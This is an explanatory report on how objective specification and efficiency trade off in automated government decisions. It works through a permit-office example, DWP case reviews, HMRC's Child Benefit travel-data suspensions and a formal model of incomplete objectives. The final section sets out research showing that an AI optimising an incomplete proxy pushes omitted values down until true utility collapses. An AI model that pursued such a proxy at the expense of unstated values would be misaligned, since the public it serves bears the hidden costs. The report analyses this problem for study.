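# Specification quality versus efficiency in automated public-sector decision systems

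## What is an objective specification, and what counts as efficiency?

An automated decision system is software that makes, or largely determines, an official decision about a person, a firm or a place. Governments use such systems to calculate benefits, choose tax returns for audit, send out inspectors, ration treatment and issue permits. Some produce decisions without an official's involvement, while others recommend a result to an official. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making Better Practice Guide* (2025), written for Australian federal agencies, covers both.

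The objective specification of an automated decision system is everything written down to define what the system works towards: the target, the rule or formula, the weights, the constraints and the evidence required before it acts. Specification quality is how fully and accurately all of this expresses the aims of the law and the policy. Agencies mostly automate to save time and money, and a system can save both even if its specification is poor. Whether good specification conflicts with efficiency depends a good deal on what counts as efficiency.

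### Four kinds of system

A fixed-rule system applies conditions that people wrote in advance. The Commonwealth Ombudsman gives the example of a program that calculates a rate of payment from a formula in legislation. Anyone who can read the rules can compare them with the Act.

A statistical score uses past cases to estimate how likely an event is, and an official or a cut-off then turns the estimate into a decision. American courts use such scores before trial to estimate the chance that a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 figure that over 60% of the US population lives in places that use them.

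An optimiser compares the available actions and picks the one with the highest value on some measure. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot in which software suggested the employment programme with the best estimated effect for each jobseeker, though the caseworkers largely ignored it. Ranking jobseekers by estimated effect instead of a risk score can change who comes first. Suppose training would cut one jobseeker's chance of staying unemployed from 80% to 78%, and another's from 50% to 30%. The first jobseeker ranks higher by risk but lower by effect.

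A language model takes its instructions in ordinary prose. In 2025 Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), used one to review the contracts of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). In code and prompts obtained by the news organisation ProPublica, he instructed the model to mark for cancellation anything that was not "directly supporting patient care". That instruction was the objective specification, and the model interpreted any terms the prompt left undefined.

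### The parts of a specification

The parts of a specification are easier to see in an invented example than in a real system, where they are usually scattered across code, contracts and manuals. Suppose a county office receives 10,000 permit applications a year for small building works, and software now approves or rejects them.

| Part | Meaning | In the permit office |
|---|---|---|
| Policy aim | What the law and the policy set out to achieve | Let harmless works start quickly; stop works that would endanger neighbours or pollute the stream |
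| Target | The quantity that the system predicts, ranks by or maximises | The chance, *p*, of an upheld complaint within two years |
| Proxy | A measurable quantity used in place of the thing that matters | Upheld complaints, in place of harm |
| Formula | The arithmetic that leads from the inputs to a decision | Score = 0.7*p* + 0.3*d*, where *d* is the share of the plot that the works would cover; refuse above 0.5 |
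| Weights | How much each term counts | 0.7 and 0.3 |
| Constraints | Limits that hold whatever the score | No approval on a protected historic site; a decision within 15 working days |
| Evidence required before action | What the office must hold before it decides | A surveyor's plan less than a year old; before any refusal, the applicant's reply |

The software receives only the rows below the policy aim, not the aim itself. The target in this office is also a proxy, because the county wants to prevent harm but predicts complaints. Proxies are common but not always necessary. When a program calculates a pension from the statutory formula, its output is exactly what the law describes. Officials may also have an override, the power to replace the system's result in an individual case.

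Choosing the target takes most of the judgement in specifying an objective. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, contrasts spam filtering, where people roughly agree on what spam is, with a company that wants software to find "good" employees. If the company defines a good employee as one who is rarely late, the software will mark down people who live far from work, who may be disproportionately poor or of immigrant background, even if nobody intended this.

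The data scientists studied in *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) relied heavily on predictive performance when they judged a target. They also asked whether the target measured the right thing, but informally and without the vocabulary of social scientists, who call this property construct validity. It is the extent to which a measure accurately reflects the concept it is meant to measure.

### How a specification fails

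Researchers have studied bad proxies more than any other failure. In the permit office, complaints track harm only where neighbours know how to complain and have time to do it, so a builder on a street of retired lawyers will look more dangerous than one working beside a hostel. Tools that predict reoffending may have the same problem. Their designers use arrests in place of offences, and the relation between the two may differ by race, as *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) notes in a review of earlier work. Designers choose many such proxies because they are convenient. Health systems that want to find the patients in greatest need often predict future spending, which Liu and colleagues attribute less to naivety than to hospitals collecting data for billing. Stating the assumption behind a proxy at least gives people a chance to object to it, a point that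 *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) takes from earlier research on measurement.

The policy aim mentions the stream, but no term or constraint in the formula does. The stream is an omitted value, something the public cares about that the objective specification leaves out. Omitting it affects decisions in the same way as giving it a weight of zero, but someone reading the formula might question an explicit zero.

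Wrong weights can do damage even when every term belongs in the formula. Suppose an applicant has a 0.4 chance of an upheld complaint and plans works that would cover 90% of the plot. The score is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.55, and the office refuses the permit. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the same applicant scores 0.45 and gets it. No one can explain the refusal without explaining why the county chose 0.7 and 0.3.

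A rule may also depart from the law. Suppose the county's statute says the office "may" refuse works on a small plot after considering the owner's circumstances, but the programmer writes a rule that refuses all such works. The Commonwealth Ombudsman lists "may" among the words that signal discretion, and advises agencies to attach to each rule the section of the Act it comes from, so that somebody can check it. Robodebt, the Australian welfare-debt scheme, notoriously used a rule that had no proper basis in law.

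A rule that was correct when written can become wrong when the law changes. In April 2022 the Australian Parliament amended the rules for jobseekers who repeatedly miss compulsory tasks such as appointments. Until then, officials had to reduce or cancel the payments of those without a reasonable excuse; the amendment let officials decide whether to do so. The agencies did not update the computer system to match. By the time the responsible department paused these cancellations in July 2024, 964 people had lost their payments automatically, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). Another 45 lost theirs after that pause under a neighbouring section of the Act, because the department did not pause cancellations under that section until September. The Ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful.

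### Measured efficiency and whole cost

Measured efficiency is the gain that an agency records, such as a lower cost per decision, a shorter processing time, or more money recovered per pound spent. HM Treasury's *The Government Efficiency Framework* (2025) sets out the British government's definition of efficiency as spending less for the same or greater output, or getting more output for the same spending. A cut made with the intention of achieving less does not qualify. Departments calculate the net saving by subtracting the cost of delivering the change from the gross saving, and they may not claim a saving that causes unplanned costs elsewhere in central or local government.

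Suppose a permit decision cost the county £60 when clerks made it and costs £10 now. With 10,000 applications a year, the gross saving is £500,000 a year. The software costs £150,000 a year to buy and maintain, so the net saving is £350,000 a year.

The office can err by refusing a permit to somebody who was entitled to it, or by granting one that it should have refused. A wrongful refusal is a type of wrongful adverse decision, which is a decision that stops, reduces, refuses or reclaims something to which the person was entitled. Statisticians would call a wrongful refusal here a false positive, because the system flagged harmless works as harmful, and a wrongful approval a false negative.

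| | Office grants | Office refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant entitled to a permit | 8,400 | 600 (wrongful adverse decisions) | 9,000 |
| Applicant not entitled | 300 (wrongful approvals) | 700 | 1,000 |
| Total | 8,700 | 1,300 | 10,000 |

The office can truthfully report that 91% of its decisions are right, even though 46% of its refusals (600 of 1,300) are wrong. A real office would struggle to fill in this table because it never observes what would have happened if it had approved the works it refused.

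The cut-off of 0.5 determines the balance between wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals. If the county raises it to 0.6, wrongful refusals might fall to 350 and wrongful approvals rise to 450. As Liu and colleagues explain, an organisation may set such a cut-off to fit its budget or to reflect how serious each type of error is relative to the other. Moving the cut-off reduces one type of error but increases the other, so to reduce both at once the county needs a better basis for its decisions, such as a target closer to actual harm.

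Whole cost is the agency's own cost plus the costs to claimants, third parties and the environment, including the costs of wrong decisions and of undoing them. Considering these wider costs is already official UK policy when appraising new proposals. The UK government's *The Green Book* (2026) defines social value to include the climate, the environment and people's wellbeing, and requires officials to consider significant costs to households, businesses and charities.

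Suppose the clerks used to make 200 wrongful refusals a year and as many wrongful approvals as the software does. The software then adds 400 wrongful refusals a year. If each costs the applicant £800 in delay and fees and costs a tribunal £200 to correct, the extra £400,000 turns the net saving of £350,000 into a loss of £50,000. HM Treasury's rules should count the tribunal's £80,000, provided that somebody traces it to the software. The applicants' £320,000 appears in no public budget. The Treasury's ban on harm to performance or outcomes arguably covers the applicants' losses, but only if the department counts wrongful refusals as an outcome.

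Counting the whole cost can also favour automation. If quicker decisions save each of the 8,400 correctly approved applicants £10, the total saving is £84,000, and the system comes out £34,000 ahead.

### Two trade-offs that people confuse

People who say that quality costs efficiency may mean either of two things, and the remedies differ.

They may mean that specifying well takes time and money, which is true. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s answered questions using knowledge that specialists supplied, and Zuiderveen Borgesius identifies the expense of entering that knowledge as one of their two main drawbacks. Machine learning removed much of the expense, because the software finds its own patterns in examples, but somebody still has to choose the target. The Commonwealth Ombudsman wants lawyers, policy staff and service managers involved as well as programmers, and warns that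 most systems will need ongoing work to update their rules. Rushing can also lead to mistakes. The VA had 30 days to review all its contracts, and Lavingia partly blamed a lack of time for the flaws in his code.

Or they may mean that a fuller objective scores lower on the old measure of efficiency. Suppose the county adds a rule that no application within 20 metres of the stream can be approved until a hydrologist has checked the plans. A programmer can write that in an afternoon. But if the rule applies to 500 applications a year and each check costs £120, the office spends £60,000 more a year, the average decision takes longer, and the recorded net saving drops to £290,000. The extra expense is real, and the county might decide that protecting the stream is not worth it. But the drop does not prove that the office has become less efficient, because the office now also protects the stream.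 Leaving the stream out to preserve the old figure has its own dangers. In formal models of incomplete objectives, harm to what is left out can grow as the system optimises the rest harder.

The cost of writing a specification can be independent of the cost of each decision made under it. The county could spend £100,000 sending inspectors to finished sites to record actual harm, which would replace complaints as the target, and each decision might still cost £10 afterwards. The stream constraint, by contrast, costs little to write but is expensive to run.

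### Specification errors, data errors and software faults

A specification error is a wrong decision that would remain even if every record were accurate and complete and the software did exactly what its instructions require. Wrong decisions can also come from data errors, such as a complaint that a clerk filed under the wrong address, or from software faults, such as a program that loses an applicant's reply before it calculates the score.

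Data errors and specification errors can be hard to tell apart. Two agencies may each hold accurate records of "income" but define the word differently, so an error arises only when one agency's system uses the other's records. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applicants, based on its past admissions. The program reproduced the earlier selectors' bias against women and people of immigrant background. He treats this as a problem of biased training data, but it is at least as much a specification error, since the admissions records were accurate and the school's mistake was to use its past decisions as the target.

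The VA contract review had all three faults. The specification was flawed because the prompt did not define "core medical/benefits" or give the model any way to judge whether a price was reasonable, and the model marked contracts for the department's internet service as cancelable. The data were deficient because the script showed the model only the first 10,000 characters of each document, and sometimes an outdated version of the contract. The model also invented figures, valuing around 1,100 contracts at $34 million each when some were worth thousands. It marked one contract, for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients, for cancellation even though it had found no information in any field. A rule on evidence that barred the model from making recommendations without the basic facts would have stopped that one, whatever the other faults. Lavingia told ProPublica that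 no contract ended without human review, and said that VA staff later corrected the wrong values.

The distinction matters most when an agency looks for the cause of a failure. The Australian jobseeker system had software problems as well as an outdated rule. IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* reports that the consultancy Deloitte found the system "increasingly unstable". DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report* mentions another review, which checked the IT system against policy and business rules. That kind of check can find code that fails to follow a rule, but it will pass code that correctly follows an unlawful one. To find an unlawful rule, someone has to compare it with the Act.

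## How much do automated decisions save, and what does the accounting leave out?

One of the better recorded gains comes from child maintenance, the money a separated parent pays towards a child's upbringing. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) built a machine-learning model to identify payment arrangements about to break down, so that caseworkers can step in early. DWP estimates that the model keeps another 715 cases a month out of arrears and saves staff time equal to 49 full-time employees. The National Audit Office, which audits central government for Parliament, reported these figures in an October 2026 press release, *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers*. If DWP's estimates are right, families get their money, the department needs fewer staff hours, and no one is obviously worse off.

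Even a model that predicts well can save very little. Since 2021 DWP has used a model to screen requests for advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first payment of Universal Credit, the main British benefit for working-age people on low incomes. A DWP spokesperson called the model "three times better at identifying fraud risk". But Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reported that it had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff turned down after the model marked them as high-risk. DWP credits its other controls with preventing far more fraud, and did not say whether the model had earned back its cost. The model also referred applicants aged 35 and over more often, although those referrals were less often correct.

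These gains are measured in different units, such as hours, pounds or cases kept out of arrears, and environmental inspectors might count violations found per visit. DWP also estimates the share of its spending that is overpaid, including overpayments nobody has caught. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), a summary of a letter to MPs, gives a Universal Credit overpayment rate of 8.5% in 2025–26, down from a peak of 14.7% in 2021–22. This rate is a better test of the whole effort than a tally of savings, because an agency cannot improve it just by recording more catches. But it is a poor test of any single tool, because everything the department did in those years affects it. The rate can also fall while the amount lost grows. Across all benefits, it fell from 3.3% to 3.2% in a year while overpayments rose from £9.4 billion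 to £9.9 billion.

### Universal Credit case reviews

DWP's largest claimed saving comes from Targeted Case Reviews, in which its own or a contractor's staff check whether an existing Universal Credit claim is correct. A spokesperson said in 2026 that the reviews had saved taxpayers £1.7 billion. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that figure and a finding by the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group at York Law School, that only 21% of reviews identify a payment error.

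The £1.7 billion in savings came mostly from the work of human reviewers, not from machine learning. DWP had planned for the equivalent of 5,930 full-time reviewers by March 2025. It is only now testing a model to choose which claims to review, and says that its staff will still make the decisions. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (October 2025) counted one machine-learning model in use at the department and four in development or testing.

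The £1.7 billion and the 21% are consistent with each other. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) contains the same percentage. By March 2025, staff had completed 1,149,940 reviews and found something wrong in 243,600 (21%) of them, including claims that paid too little. The last row of the table is the recorded savings divided by the number of reviews.

| | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
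|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews completed | 24,180 | 202,130 | 923,630 |
| Share finding an error | 32% | 24% | 20% |
| Savings recorded | £37 million | £230 million | £901 million |
| Savings per review | about £1,530 | about £1,140 | about £980 |

The saving per review fell by roughly a third while the number of reviews grew 38-fold. The department may have reviewed the most suspicious claims first, which would explain the fall, though the figures are also consistent with other causes.

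The savings also depend on how long DWP assumes each error would have lasted. When a reviewer finds an overpayment, DWP counts the amount already overpaid and adds what it would have gone on overpaying, which it calculates by multiplying the weekly or monthly error by the assumed duration. For a claim that is £100 a month too high, it would record £1,800 in future savings if it assumed the error would have lasted another 18 months, and £900 if it assumed nine. No one can observe the true duration, because the review ended the error.

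The total also depends on when DWP counts the savings. If it counts the whole saving in the month staff found the error, the reviews had saved £1,168 million by March 2025. If it counts each avoided payment only when it would have fallen due, they had saved £581 million, with the rest to be counted in later years. The National Audit Office used the lower figure, which was still 11% more than DWP had expected. Reports of the £1.7 billion figure did not specify which method was used.

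Whether a review is worthwhile depends on more than how often it finds an error. Let *h* be the share of reviews that find one, *s* the average saving when they do, *c* the agency's cost per review, and *b* the average burden on a person whose claim was correct all along. The average value of a review is then

*hs* − *c* − (1 − *h*)*b*.

DWP's figures to March 2025 put the average saving per review, *hs*, at about £1,016. If each review cost DWP £300 (an invented figure), the reviews would do more harm than good only if the burden on each claimant whose claim was correct, *b*, exceeded about £900. A programme in which four reviews in five find no error can therefore still be worth running. But DWP's accounts contain no estimate of *b*, and by March 2025 more than 900,000 reviews had ended without finding an error.

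For *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 people who had been through a review and concluded that their accounts raise significant questions about fair process. The interviews can reveal what kinds of burden exist, but 22 are not enough to estimate *b* for a million people.

### Return on investment

Officials often summarise such sums as a return on investment, which here means the fraud and error prevented for every £1 spent on preventing it. The Cabinet Office and HM Treasury usually expect at least 3:1. A senior DWP official told MPs that case reviews had initially delivered 7:1, but DWP later corrected the record to say that 7:1 was the return it had initially expected.

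The numerator of the ratio is usually a projection based on assumed durations of the kind just described. The denominator includes only what the agency spends, and sometimes that is unknown too. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026) reports that the British government told MPs in 2026 that its financial systems did not allow it to publish departments' annual spending on digital transformation. A few months earlier, the same committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) had listed a supposed £45 billion annual saving from digitisation as an example of hype. DWP's commitment to save £14.6 billion by the end of 2030–31, which it restated in the UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), does not deduct costs.

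The calculation of an agency's return leaves out claimants' costs, so the agency can improve that return by dropping a check its staff used to make and asking claimants to prove the same thing themselves. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, did almost exactly that in 2025.

### The pilot of HMRC's travel data

HMRC pays Child Benefit to 6.9 million families. In 2024–25 it overpaid an estimated £270 million, or 2% of the total. Claimants must normally live in the UK, but HMRC may hear nothing from a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday, so it can keep paying people who emigrated years ago. In 2021 it began discussing with the Home Office whether international travel records could identify them. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes what followed.

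The Home Office compared claimants' names with airline data and returned the names of those who seemed to have been out of the country for 12 weeks or more. This apparent absence served as a proxy for no longer living in the UK, though both the Home Office and HMRC knew its weaknesses. Airlines submit passengers' details before departure, so a family that cancels its holiday can look as if it went. The data also miss journeys home by ferry, so a family that flew out can appear to be still abroad after it has returned. The Home Office advised HMRC not to decide anyone's residence from the data alone.

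HMRC therefore required further evidence before it acted. Experienced staff searched the payroll tax records for signs that each claimant had held a job in the UK during or after the apparent absence, and removed those who had from the list of cases. HMRC told the auditors that it did not use automated decision-making. Its staff did make each suspension by hand, but the data matching determined which families they reviewed.

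The pilot ran from March to December 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office returned 4,262 matches. HMRC removed 79 for reasons such as the claimant's death, and another 527 (12% of the original matches) because of the payroll check. It immediately suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 and wrote to them asking for proof of residence. It found 61% of them (2,245) ineligible, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit enquiries.

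HMRC estimated that the pilot had prevented £15 million in incorrect payments, and projected gross savings of £366 million over five years. With smaller compliance work added, it expected to save £389 million at a cost of £28 million, a return of about 14:1. It had earlier estimated the annual loss from claimants who leave the country at only £10 million to £30 million. HMRC told the auditors that the earlier estimate was conservative and left out losses prevented in later years, so much of the difference comes from how many years of payments each estimate counts.

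In the pilot, 61% of the suspended claimants were ineligible, but the other 39%, or 1,411 families, were entitled to the payments HMRC had stopped. HMRC still judged that the pilot had exceeded its objectives. The 14:1 ratio does not account for the trouble the suspensions caused these families. In its equality assessment before the rollout, HMRC expected eligible claimants to face a "small additional administrational burden" and thought this better than asking every claimant to reconfirm eligibility periodically. That comparison is fair but incomplete, because HMRC could also have asked the matched families for evidence first and suspended their payments only if they failed to give it.

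### The rollout

HMRC had meant to staff the full scheme with people experienced in tax credit compliance, but they were not available in time. It used temporary staff instead and judged the payroll check too complicated for them. In May 2025 a workshop of operational, analytical and policy staff moved the check to the end of the process, so that it took place after payments had stopped. Dunton (2025) reported in *HMRC dubbed 'cavalier' over Child Benefit fraud crackdown* that HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, later confirmed that the department had "streamlined" the programme. No senior official was responsible for the scheme as a whole, and nobody formally assessed the risk of dropping the check.

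The same workshop lengthened the letter to claimants who had travelled to the European Economic Area. The new version had 14 pages and over 70 questions. HMRC had not tested the longer letter, and believes most of the suspended claimants received it.

The Home Office's search period also changed, without HMRC planning it, from the previous 12 months in the pilot to five years in the rollout. HMRC did not notice until after the rollout had begun, because the proportion of claimants matched had stayed about the same. A longer search can find old absences that are irrelevant to the present claim. Some of the enquiries concerned children who had not been born when the parent was supposedly abroad.

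HMRC began by opening 200 to 400 enquiries a week in August 2025 and was opening as many as 5,200 a week by October. It tracked how many claims were ineligible and how much money it had saved, but had no direct measure of what claimants went through. Complaints about Child Benefit as a whole did not rise, but telephone calls did, and by mid-October HMRC realised something had gone wrong. It stopped opening enquiries at the end of that month, after suspending 23,794 families' payments.

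The proxy could fail badly for a particular group, such as claimants in Northern Ireland. People there can fly out of Belfast, fly back to Dublin and drive home across a border where no one records them. HMRC opened enquiries into 826 claimants there, and 744 of them, or 90%, turned out to be eligible.

HMRC reintroduced a simpler payroll check and by mid-November had automatically restored 5,327 payments. It let people confirm their eligibility by phone without sending documents and gave them four more weeks to reply. It also apologised and offered compensation to those who could show loss or distress. The National Audit Office then compared the two stages as far as it could, using figures from April 2026.

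| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Confirmed eligible through an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Removed by a payroll check | 527 (13%), before suspension | 5,327 (22%), after suspension |
| Still open | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The pilot's figure is 54% here, not 61%, because the auditors counted everyone HMRC investigated, including those it removed before opening an enquiry. On this basis, 59% of families in the rollout were either eligible or removed by the payroll check, compared with 46% in the pilot.

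### How much of the harm came from the missing check?

Much of the criticism of HMRC centred on the payroll check. If HMRC had kept it, and it had picked out the same people as the later version did, 5,327 families would not have lost a payment. HMRC would still have suspended 8,829 families whom it later confirmed as eligible. The missing check therefore accounts for about 38% of the 14,156 wrongful suspensions.

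A second calculation gives a similar answer. In the pilot, with the check in place, 39% of the suspended families were eligible. The same rate among 23,794 enquiries would have produced about 9,200 wrongful suspensions. Most of the harm in the rollout therefore came from repeating the pilot's error rate across six and a half times as many cases, and from keeping the pilot's rule of suspending first and asking afterwards.

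Neither calculation is exact. The National Audit Office did not audit the underlying figures, and it warns that the two stages are hard to compare because the timing of the payroll check changed. HMRC attributes the lower share of ineligible claimants to the telephone confirmations, and says its simplified payroll check was less rigorous and tended to favour the claimant. The auditors agree that accepting someone's word by telephone probably lowered the standard of evidence. Some families counted as eligible may therefore have been ineligible. It is also unknown how much the five-year search contributed.

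HMRC had assumed it would save £128 million in the first year from 20,475 ineligible Child Benefit claims, or about £6,250 each. It recorded £60 million from around 9,500, or about £6,300 each. The shortfall came almost entirely from finding fewer ineligible claims, partly because HMRC paused with more than 14,000 matches still unopened. At current rates, £6,300 is roughly three years of Child Benefit for a family of average size, so most of each recorded saving must be payments from earlier or later years.

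### Corrected figures and a new process

In January 2026 Marks told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that 17,048 of the 23,794 claimants were legitimate (Sledge, 2026, *HMRC slammed for 'egregious error' as 71% wrongly accused*). Newspapers reported that 71% had been wrongly accused. HMRC withdrew the figure in March because its staff had included cases that they had screened out at the start and never opened (Beyond the Vote, 2026, *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise*). The corrected count was 13,700 eligible and 9,600 ineligible, with about 500 cases open.

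The count has since moved slightly in the claimants' favour. By 27 July 2026, HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 as eligible and 9,300 (39% of closed cases) as ineligible, according to a letter to the committee (Marks, 2026). The National Audit Office's press release on the case puts the number of eligible claimants who lost payments without warning at "over 8000". That figure appears to omit the 5,327 claimants whom the payroll check cleared after they had lost their payments.

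Even correct figures were misleading early on. Of the cases HMRC had closed by the end of December 2025, only 8% were ineligible. By the end of February the share was 41%, because HMRC could close a case quickly when a claimant proved eligibility but took longer to confirm that a claim was ineligible.

HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 with 50 new enquiries a week. Claimants now have a month to reply before HMRC suspends payments, and a further month after that. HMRC again checks payroll records at the start of the process, the Home Office's data now cover ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys, and HMRC no longer pursues people from Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland. Of about 650 cases closed by late July, almost half were ineligible. HMRC had opened nearly 4,100 cases, so that share could still change a lot.

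In September 2026 Marks said that HMRC expected to save less than the £350 million it had forecast in 2024. To make up some of the shortfall, HMRC proposes to search a longer period of travel, which it previously did by mistake, and to exclude absences from before the family's claim began. The Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC's anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026) announced an inquiry and asked for evidence by 3 July 2026. No report appears to have followed yet. The committee's chair, Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, called the method "promising" and the first rollout "poorly managed" in Civil Service World's *HMRC 'must learn lessons' from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud*.

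### When the saving is people who drop out

HMRC's process has another weakness that does not show up in a count of eligible and ineligible claimants. If a claimant did not answer the letter, HMRC ended the payments. Many of those people had presumably emigrated, but others may have moved house, failed to understand 14 pages of questions, or decided that the money was not worth the trouble. HMRC would count these others as ineligible too, and record their stopped payments as a saving. By the end of April 2026, about 300 claimants had overturned a finding against them by asking HMRC to reconsider, but that figure leaves out anyone wrongly cut off who did not ask.

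Wu and Meyer (2023) measured such an effect in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*. In 2007 Indiana began hiring contractors led by IBM to process welfare claims. People who had dealt with a local caseworker now had to use call centres and online forms. The system reached about two-thirds of Indiana's counties before the state cancelled the contract in 2009.

Some counties automated and others did not, so the economists compared the change in enrolment in the automated counties with the change elsewhere over the same period. Statewide influences, such as the recession, should drop out of this comparison. The remaining difference is an estimate of the effect of automation, provided that enrolment in the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. The economists' linked administrative records covered nearly three million recipients.

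One year after automation, enrolment had fallen by 15% in food assistance, 24% in cash assistance for poor families, and 4% in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Wu and Meyer attribute the differences largely to recertification, which requires people already on a programme to prove again that they qualify, and which was more burdensome in some programmes than in others. Enrolment fell more in poorer counties.

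The study also distinguishes between people who never enrolled in a programme and people who dropped out after enrolling. Those whom the new process kept from enrolling were less needy than average, as one might hope if a burden mainly discourages people who could manage without help. Those who dropped out were more needy. Averaging the two groups would have hidden this difference.

Enrolment figures don't show whether each person who left was entitled to stay, and some must have been ineligible. But the eligibility rules were the same in both sets of counties, and a system that successfully removed ineligible people would not be expected to lose its neediest existing recipients. The damage also outlasted the contract, since much of the fall in Medicaid enrolment persisted after Indiana abandoned the system.

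A fall in enrolment looks like success in a budget. Suppose a state spends $100 million a year on food assistance in the counties that use automated decisions. If enrolment there falls by 15%, spending falls by about $15 million, but the accounts don't record how much of that would have gone to people who qualified. To find out, the agency has to follow up with those who left, for example by telephoning a random sample of them.

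### A ledger of whole cost

A ledger can keep these things apart. The one below uses HMRC's first rollout, with the figures where they exist.

| Entry | Who gains or pays | How to count it | HMRC's first rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments to ineligible people that stop | Taxpayers gain | A saving, as far as the assumed duration is right | About £60 million |
| Staff time no longer needed | The agency gains | A saving only if nobody else has to do the work | HMRC dropped the payroll check, then had to bring it back |
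| Building, running and repairing the system | The agency pays | Subtract | Revised costs not yet published; over 22,500 calls from claimants |
| Time spent proving eligibility | Claimants pay | Subtract | About 14,400 eligible families |
| Money withheld and later repaid | Claimants go without | No saving; subtract the hardship | Average length of suspension unknown |
| Money that entitled people never recover | Claimants lose | No saving; remove it from the first row | Unknown |

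The accounting includes few figures for claimants because HMRC did not collect them. HMRC could not tell the National Audit Office how long eligible families had waited, on average, for their payments to resume. It pointed out that it had paid only £3,200 in compensation, to 51 claimants, but that figure covers only people who asked for compensation and could show loss or distress. A family with two children that went eight weeks without the benefit had effectively lent the government about £360, whether or not it complained.

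Money that entitled people never recover distorts the accounts most, because an agency that fails to identify it will record it as a saving. This false saving grows as letters and forms get worse, because fewer people recover what they are owed.

Even so, the scheme's benefits might have exceeded its harms with all the harms counted. Dividing £60 million by 14,400 eligible families gives about £4,200. Leaving aside HMRC's own costs, the average harm per eligible family would have had to exceed that amount for the rollout to do more harm than good in money terms. For most families the harm was probably far lower, though this calculation gives no extra weight to a pound taken from a household that cannot pay its rent.

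The stronger criticism is that HMRC could have avoided much of the harm cheaply. If it had given every claimant a month to reply before suspending payments, as it does now, it would have paid the 9,300 ineligible claimants for one month longer. At about £170 a month for an average family, that comes to £1.6 million, less than 3% of the recorded saving, and HMRC could have tried to recover it afterwards.

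## Why can pursuing an incomplete objective harder make the result worse?

An agency that measures its savings but not the burden on claimants, as HMRC did with Child Benefit, can improve every figure it records while the public becomes worse off. This can happen without bad data or bad intentions if the objective omits something valuable that competes with its stated goals for money, staff or time.

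### The incomplete-objective model

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when pursuing an incomplete objective harder is certain to make the result worse. In its model, a person can change the world only through a powerful robot and cannot list for it everything she cares about. A public office is in much the same position with its decision software.

The model describes the world by *L* attributes. For a permit office, these might be the speed of its decisions, their accuracy and the cleanliness of the stream. The person's utility, *U*, rises with each attribute. A shared resource constraint limits the attributes, so once all resources are in use, increasing one attribute means reducing another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

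The robot receives a proxy for *U* that includes only *J* of the *L* attributes. It then gradually raises the proxy towards the highest value the constraint allows. The proxy doesn't penalize the omitted attributes, but they use resources that could raise its value.

If this process settles, every attribute the objective leaves out ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could score higher by reducing it slightly to increase an attribute the objective includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this need not be bad, because the minimum might be tolerable.

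Their main theorem covers the cases where it is bad. Pick any level of utility, however low. Optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually push true utility down to that level or below it if two conditions hold:

- The feasible states that are at least as good as the chosen level form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded. Loosely, a big enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.
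- At least one unmentioned attribute has a low enough floor.

The first condition is also necessary for a guarantee this general. If it fails, there is an incomplete proxy that the robot could pursue forever without utility staying below some fixed level.

### Ten units of effort

Suppose an office divides 10 units of effort between speed, *s*, and environmental care, *e*. The public's utility is ln *s* + ln *e*, and the proxy is ln *s*. The logarithms express diminishing returns, so going from one unit of care to two adds as much utility as going from four to eight. The office starts with *s* = 2 and keeps moving effort into speed.

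| Speed, *s* | Care, *e* | Proxy, ln *s* | Public's utility, ln *s* + ln *e* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.69 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.08 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.29 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 2.30 | −2.30 |

The proxy rises throughout the table. Utility also rises at first, because the office was too slow, but it peaks at *s* = 5 and then falls without limit as care approaches zero. The trade-off is worst in the last steps. Between *s* = 9 and *s* = 9.99, the proxy rises by 0.10 and utility falls by 4.50.

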